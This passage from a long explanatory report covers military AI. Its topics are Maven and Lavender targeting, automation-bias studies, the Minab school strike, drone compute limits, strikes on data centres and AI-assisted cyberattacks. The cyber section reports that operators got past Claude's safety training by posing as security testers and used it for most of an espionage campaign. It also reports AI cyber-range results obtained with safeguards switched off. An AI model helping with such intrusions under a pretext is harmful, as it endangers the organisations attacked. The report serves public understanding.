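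Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many users probably never propose a target, since Maven is also used for jobs such as clearing intelligence for release to allies.

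### Gospel and Lavender

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* notes that Israel had been using AI to recommend targets for years before the Iran war. Its two best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which recommends people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and a new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting.

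Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They told him that the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the software about 90% accurate, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour shifts.

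The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the conditions of international law.

The two sides disagree less about the software than about how people used it. A program that cross-references phone records, contacts and addresses can easily also produce a score, whatever its owner calls it. The important question is whether analysts independently examined each name. Abraham's evidence that many didn't is detailed testimony from anonymous insiders, which outsiders can't check. Israel has not published the review records that would settle the matter.

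### How much time there was to check

After the first day in Iran, the Americans went on to strike about 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, unless the tenfold figure refers to what the same number of staff could do. By July, finding targets quickly was no longer the main constraint. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

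The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a book on Project Maven, put its capacity at 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, fifty reviewers each working a 12-hour shift would have an average of 7.2 minutes per target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps aimed higher, for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chose and those it dismissed.

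| Pace | Reviewers | Average time per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 342 a day (the 38-day average in Iran) | 50, each working 12 hours | 105 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 50, each working 12 hours | 36 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 50, each working 12 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 50, all on duty at once | 3 minutes |

If two people had to check each target separately, every figure in the last column would halve. But planners can study fixed sites such as bases long before a war, so not all of the first day's targets needed their first review that day. Review times also vary a good deal around the averages. An isolated radar may take a minute, and a building in a town may take hours.

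Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI may select targets faster than humans can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who doubts that faster strikes win wars, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small". At 36 minutes a target, though, a reviewer could still compare an old satellite image with a new one. Whether reviewers use that time depends partly on how much they trust the AI's recommendation.

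### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Students working without a computer aid caught nearly all of the events they were supposed to respond to. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only about 60% of the events it failed to report, even though their instruments showed those events. Many also followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it.

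In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants judged from pictures whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, and how reliable they made the adviser sound. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, an organisation that has doubled its number of Maven users in nine months should worry, because many of the new users will know a little about AI and rely on it too much.

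A second paper from 2024, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments in which participants saw a quick series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to launch a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen recommendation. When it disagreed with the participants, they reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

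None of these participants were trained targeting officers, who might be more sceptical, and no lives were at stake. The experiment with the random robot also tested how people treat bad advice, not how often real systems give it. But in both of the 2024 studies, people had to answer before they received any advice, which probably helped them resist it, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. One simple precaution would be to hide the label until the reviewer has made a judgment. Another would be to add known false targets to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve.

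### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a wall separated it from the rest of the site by 2016. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

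A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February. It counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier counts were higher, with RUSI putting the figure at nearly 200. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April, Egypt Independent reported, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November, so most of the explanation of what went wrong comes from anonymous officials.

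Accounts of the Minab school strike agree that the targeting data was out of date. American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a note from one analyst that went unread and systems that did not exchange data.

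AI's role is less certain. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that staff who checked the site against old records had no strong reason to doubt it was a military site, unless they also compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones. In September, Bloomberg gave software a larger role. Its sources said that Maven had recommended the school among the sites to attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

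Excessive trust in software is only part of the explanation. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If both accounts are right, the staff followed the software's advice only when it helped them work faster, which looks as much like a response to pressure from above as automation bias.

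Software therefore probably helped to put the school on the list, but it did not create the error in the database or order the strike. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg's account also describes a human decision. A slower staff working from the same record without Maven might well have bombed the same building. They would have had more time to notice the playground, but the record had already been wrong for about ten years. The published accounts do not establish whether Claude handled the site's record.

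Lawfare argued that the blame lies with the Defense Department, whether or not it used AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to treating AI as a separate source of error, because AI can amplify failures that an organisation already has. The second view fits Minab better. A wrong database entry can do much more harm when software turns the whole database into a strike list than when people consult it slowly.

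### Does the software make strikes safer?

The best evidence in defense of these systems concerns threat warnings rather than targeting. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers over 300 km in 25 minutes, so a warning that slow could easily arrive too late. Conley said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He has not said how many, and he was praising his own command's work, but the benefit is plausible. A false warning also usually does much less harm than a false target.

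Better information could protect civilians too. After Minab, CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. A program that compared every site on a target list with recent images might well have identified the school, and few human staffs could check thousands of sites that way. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to act on each flag. Before Minab, staff reportedly ignored alerts they had received.

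People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, because staff had misidentified them. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support systems could help fewer people plan faster without losing quality or human judgment. It bases this on case studies of ammunition supply and air mission scheduling, where mistakes are usually easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

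Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then, and the comparison doesn't show how accurate those analysts would be at the end of a long shift. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of a person and the software working together, which is how the Pentagon intends Maven to be used. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing judgment, but it gives no error rates to support this.

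More accurate targeting could still kill more civilians if the number of strikes also rises. If software cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 2% to 1% but raised the total from 100 to 1,000 strikes a day, the number hitting the wrong target would rise from 2 to 10 a day. A commander could instead keep to 100 strikes a day and use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly.

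Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up these errors. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results, because then nobody can tell whether the tools help or hurt. Two weeks after the strike on the school, Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians.

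## The data centres, links and chips that military AI depends on

To use a large AI model in a data centre, a drone must send its pictures over a link and wait for an answer while it flies.

### Delay and bandwidth

Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km up. A message and its reply each travel up to the satellite and back down, roughly 144,000 km in total, which takes a radio signal nearly half a second. Delays in the equipment at each end bring the round trip to about 0.6 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 18 metres. A good ground network or a low-orbit satellite can offer a round trip of 0.05 seconds, during which the drone covers 1.5 metres. Most trucks are shorter than 18 metres, so steering corrections over the slower link could easily come too late to hit a moving one.

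The model also needs time to compute. Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, timed a small model that answers questions about pictures, with 256 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It took 2.76 seconds per question on an Nvidia Jetson, the product line that investigators found in Russian drones, and 0.72 seconds on a cloud server. These times leave out transmission, so the cloud is faster only if sending the picture takes less than about two seconds. The researchers used a record of a real mobile connection, which averaged 65 megabits a second in its best stretch and 2.1 in its worst. In two seconds, the worst stretch could carry only about half a megabyte, and at times it carried nothing.

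Azimi and colleagues also tried splitting the model, so that the drone converts the picture into numbers and the cloud uses them to work out the answer. This cut the computing time to 2.09 seconds, but the numbers can take up more space than the photograph. A square picture becomes about 627,000 numbers, or 10 megabits at 16 bits each, which would take almost five seconds to send at the slow rate.

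A drone's own radio can be slower still. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field radio that sent about 0.1 megabits a second. Sending one small picture took eight seconds, and a commercial cloud model took about two more to reply. A drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel about 300 metres in that time. Stronger compression would shorten the wait, but the picture would lose some detail.

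Many drones may also have to share the same links. A thousand video feeds at 5 megabits a second need 5 gigabits a second, about 77 times what that mobile connection carried in its best stretch. If each drone analysed its own video and sent only a label, a position and a time, perhaps 100 bytes every second, the thousand drones would need 0.8 megabits a second in total. But people at headquarters would then see only the label and would have to ask for a picture to check it.

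The usual compromise is for a large model in a data centre or command post to do the planning and for the drone's onboard chip to control the last seconds of flight. TechSpot described a military test in California in which the startup Scout AI gave an order to a model with more than 100 billion parameters. That model planned the mission and assigned tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and drones. The system then found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

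This division of labour limits what a human in the loop can do, because any approval has to come before the link is lost. If a jammer cuts the link when a drone flying at 30 metres a second is 300 metres from its target truck, nobody can call off the strike in the last ten seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

### Fitting a model onto a drone

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, and one with 10 billion needs 20. The Jetson that Cai and colleagues chose has 16 gigabytes, which the model must share with the camera and navigation software. The Jetson weighs about 180 grams and draws 25 watts.

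The main way to shrink a model is quantization, which means rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. A 4-bit parameter can have only 16 values, so the software usually keeps a separate scale for each small block of parameters to limit rounding errors. At 4 bits, the 10-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 5 gigabytes, which fits, but the 100-billion-parameter model still needs about 50. Developers can also remove the parameters that matter least, or train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which is called distillation.

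A model that fits on a drone's computer may still be too slow. On the Jetson, a model with 8 billion parameters took more than 3.3 seconds per question. Cai and colleagues chose a 4-bit version of Qwen with only half a billion parameters, which took about 0.8 seconds. They used it to set how much room the drone should leave around each kind of object. The model did not steer the drone, and the camera software kept running ten times a second while the model processed a question.

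A model this small makes many mistakes. In simulated landings among moving people, the drone succeeded in 34% of trials with ordinary obstacle avoidance, but in 6% when the language model was added. The rate rose to 96% when the researchers connected the model to a safety database and restricted its answers to a fixed format. In a separate simulated street test, the drone had stored answers for every kind of object it met, so the model never had to assess anything new in flight. The researchers wanted to keep drones away from people, but weapon designers face the same limits on weight, power and memory, and mistakes would matter most with unfamiliar objects.

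### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Software-only AI isn't limited to what a small chip can run, but it needs servers, cables, cooling and a lot of electricity. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune (2026) reported that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war.

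A drone can stop servers without destroying them. Amazon's first notice about one of the UAE sites, quoted by 404 Media, described sparks and a fire. Firefighters then shut off the power, including the backup generators, and Amazon later reported water damage from the firefighting.

Amazon groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of one another (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one zone fails, the others take over. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attack impaired two of the three UAE zones at once. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in any given week, independently of the others, two or more would fail in the same week about once in 64 years. That estimate does not apply when an enemy can attack all three zones on the same day, because the failures are no longer independent.

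The outages disrupted several large UAE banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing service Careem, according to Tom's Hardware. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, says further attacks damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles. Nobody confirmed this, and Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

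In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon also gave up on one of the three UAE zones. By then, most customers in the UAE had resumed work in other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

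Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the sites for supporting enemy forces, but nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using them. Neither Amazon nor the Pentagon answered DefenseScoop's question about this for *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the outlet that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive American government work in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, says American rules generally require such government work to stay in the country, but that militaries have a reason to run AI close to the fighting because they need quick answers.

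Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, yet American forces went on striking hundreds of targets a day for weeks. The attack on the data centres slowed their targeting little, if at all. RUSI considers it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites were used for military work, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten off investors in the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

### Bombing a shared building

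A data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The building itself must serve the military or be about to, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. The attacker must establish this before attacking. Iranian state television said the Guards had struck the sites "to identify the role of these centres", which Just Security points out is not a permissible reason.

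Lawyers disagree about attacks on buildings that hold both military and civilian data. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building becomes a target, and the attacker does not have to weigh damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage and try to reduce it. Under the American and Israeli view, one military customer could expose every bank with servers in the same building to attack, probably without the banks knowing.

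Cloud providers do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between regions. An attacker will therefore rarely know whose work a data centre is running, and may gain little from destroying the building if the military customer has a backup elsewhere. Civilians without backups may suffer most of the harm. Other armed forces may still attack data centres. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Guards.

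Backups also make an AI model hard to destroy. A 100-billion-parameter model that takes up 200 gigabytes can be copied over a 10-gigabit link in less than three minutes, and the copy can run wherever there are enough free chips, though the chips are harder to replace. Gorman also warned that few fibre-optic routes and undersea cables connect the Gulf to the rest of the world, so an attacker who cut them could stop customers from moving their work out of the region.

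A data centre built for the largest AI models is a better target than a single running copy of a model, because it is expensive, hard to hide and slow to rebuild. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI data centre in Abu Dhabi that would draw a gigawatt of power. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Some strategists have also discussed threatening rivals' data centres to stop a superintelligence.

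### When the provider cuts off the service

An army can lose access to a data centre without being attacked, because the owner is often a private company. In August 2025, the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* notes that the recordings reportedly helped the unit prepare deadly airstrikes.

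On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had reviewed only its own records, such as accounts and emails, and not the stored data. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not see. A provider that respects its customers' privacy may therefore have to rely on press reports to learn how they use its service.

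The cut-off seems to have done little damage. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Moving all 11,500 terabytes in a week would take 150 gigabits a second, 30 times the rate of the thousand video feeds, so the unit may well have moved only part of the data that quickly. Israeli officials said that the unit had a backup and that the military had lost no operational capability. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that intelligence analysis might become less efficient for a while. The military also kept its other Microsoft services. A cut-off could do far more harm if the provider gave no warning and the customer had no backup.

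Replacing an AI model can take longer than moving files. Just Security reports that when Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, he still planned to keep Claude in American military systems for up to six months.

Governments can reduce their dependence by buying from several companies, as the Pentagon does through a $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They can also keep the servers in their own country. Israel does this under its Nimbus agreement with Amazon and Google, which also sets terms for how the government may use the servers.

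A cloud that the government owns gives it more control, because no company can switch it off. But the government has to pay for the spare capacity, and all of its sites may be within range of enemy weapons. A military data centre is also clearly a lawful target. Ukraine instead runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud, and RUSI points out that the country kept expanding its online public services under Russian bombardment. The Gulf strikes are a reason to spread data across several countries and Microsoft's decision is a reason to keep it at home, so the choice depends on whether a government has more to fear from missiles or from its suppliers.

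An army could instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Qwen, the model in Cai and colleagues' drone software, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but American researchers ran it without connecting to Alibaba's servers. A 4-bit model with 100 billion parameters could run on a single powerful server in a bunker or a truck, though a busy headquarters would need many servers. The army would have to buy and protect the chips and test the model itself. No supplier could then cut off its access to the model, even for the kind of use that led Microsoft to act against Unit 8200.

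## Cyberattacks and false information as weapons without a machine

Hackers also benefit from models that no supplier can switch off. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that many hackers now combine free hacking software with "cheap, capable open models". These hackers control no weapon, so the harm they can do depends on what the hacked computers control and who trusts the information those computers display.

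### What AI agents can do in a break-in

To break into a network, attackers first survey it to learn which machines they can reach and what software runs on them. They look for a weakness, such as a programming error or a leaked password, and use it to get in. Then they collect more passwords and move from machine to machine until they can copy the data they want or disrupt the system. They spend much of this process trying things that fail.

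AI agents suit cyberattacks because each attempt, such as trying a password, usually gives a clear result. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude for nearly all stages of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. Piscitello, in *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, lists the tasks they gave Claude, from the first survey to data extraction.

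Anthropic estimated that its model Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because only a few of the intrusions succeeded and the operators had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that did not work.

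Models have improved a lot since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one of the harder ranges that followed, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

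AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would find the models less helpful for it. But the models' hacking skills also work outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

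### How software can break machines

Power stations, factories and waterworks use small industrial computers, called controllers, to open valves and set the speed of motors. An attacker who changes a controller's instructions can push the equipment beyond its limits. Mechanical safety devices often prevent damage, so the attacker also needs to know the particular plant well.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that spread between computers and damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, where the fast-spinning tubes enriched uranium. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has admitted this. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so Stuxnet travelled on USB sticks. It did no harm to most of the computers it infected, but when it found the arrangement of controllers and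 motors that Natanz used, it changed the centrifuges' speed to strain them.

Stuxnet also deceived the plant's operators. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems expert, found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop during the attack, so the plant appeared to be running normally. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, roughly a tenth of those installed, but replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

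Skilled teams spent years building Stuxnet, which delayed Iran's uranium enrichment. AI could shorten the work by reading manuals and analysing a controller's code. A newer version of Claude Mythos completed Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. No earlier model had completed it. But Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. An AI without a body would have to rely on a simulation or get people to do the tests.

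Known cyberattacks have done far less damage than a war. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An attack that wrecked large transformers would be much worse, since replacements can take a year or more. To match a bombing campaign, an attacker would probably have to destroy transformers at many sites before operators could disconnect the remaining ones.

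### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. The attackers were using agent software designed for security testing. The agents were faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, and they cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

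Cheaper attacks can do more damage even without new methods, because more targets become worth trying. Suppose one organisation in 200 still has a well-known weakness. If each attempt costs $500 in skilled labour, an attacker will spend $100,000 on average to find one victim. At $5 an attempt, the average falls to $1,000, and a small hospital or town council may become worth attacking.

It is unclear how much the total number of attacks has grown. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws being discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The later warning may reflect new reports, or AI attacks may partly have replaced ones people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

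The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau called the campaigns "SI-enabled". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a Trump administration order tells agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so the warning doesn't mean that a superintelligence is attacking anyone. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI didn't name any victims or say how many incidents there were, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

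The warning centres on Artex, an open-source testing tool that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried it after 8 October. By late November, internet scans had found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but the timing suggests that removing the original did little to stop people from using copies.

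There is much less public evidence of AI-assisted attacks on military networks. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described an attack on the country's security and defence sector with malware called LAMEHUG, which it tentatively linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware connected to a Qwen model over the internet and used it to write commands for gathering files from the infected computer. An ordinary script could have done the same, so this looks more like an experiment than a breakthrough. In November 2026, outages affected several American agencies, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults. Armed forces rarely publicise break-ins and may not notice the best ones, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that their networks are safe.

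### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker's agent can fail and try again, but a defender's agent acts on systems that people are using, where a bad firewall rule or a faulty fix can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Chismon wrote that company directors might see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. Defensive work also has no clear signal of success, because a quiet network may be secure or already infiltrated. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

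Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month in 2026. Well-maintained software may also run short of easy flaws. R&D World reports that Mythos found only one confirmed vulnerability, a minor one, in the 178,000 lines of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But earlier AI tools had already found more flaws in curl, so the result might also mean that few were left to find.

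A software fix helps only those who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. If a company takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Installing fixes within three days would reduce it to two days. But a waterworks that can update its pump controllers only during an annual shutdown would wait six months on average, and the maker of an old controller may no longer issue fixes.

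Hostile states also attack infrastructure that has old equipment. The NCSC linked 200 attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure to such states in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's forecast that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that the US government support open-source defensive tools and pay important non-profits to find and fix flaws. That would help produce fixes, but a waterworks would still need money and spare equipment to install them without cutting off the water.

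Today's attack agents make so many attempts that defenders can easily detect them, but the NCSC warns that future versions could be stealthier. For the next few years, AI will probably make well-run software companies safer and neglected infrastructure less safe.

### False reports in a crisis

An attacker can also mislead the people who give the orders, as in Musk's story of the airliner and the anonymous tip. This has worked without AI. In May 2017, hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency. Qatar denied them within hours, but less than two weeks later Saudi Arabia and three other countries cut off relations and began a blockade. They had long-standing quarrels with Qatar, so the forgery may have been more a pretext than a cause. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat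 by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel replied that the story was false, and the dispute went no further.

AI makes it easier to forge a voice. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials described the attempt as unsuccessful. Sensor data can also be false. In June 2021, public ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed it moored in Odesa. A navy with its own radar would soon have discovered the error.

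False reports are most dangerous when several seem to confirm one another. Suppose leaders think there is a 5% chance that an attack has begun. They then get a report of a kind that arrives in 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. The probability rises to 32%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 81%. But if one forger produced both, the second adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 32%. An AI that can write the intercepted message, imitate the officer's voice and fake the satellite picture makes it easier to trick leaders into treating forged reports as independent. Calling the officer back on a known line would expose a cloned voice, but leaders may not have the few minutes this takes after a nuclear warning.

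### Persuasion experiments and real campaigns

Changing the minds of a whole population is a slower way to use false information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models with nearly 77,000 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations typically lasted about nine minutes. The researchers compared these participants with a control group.

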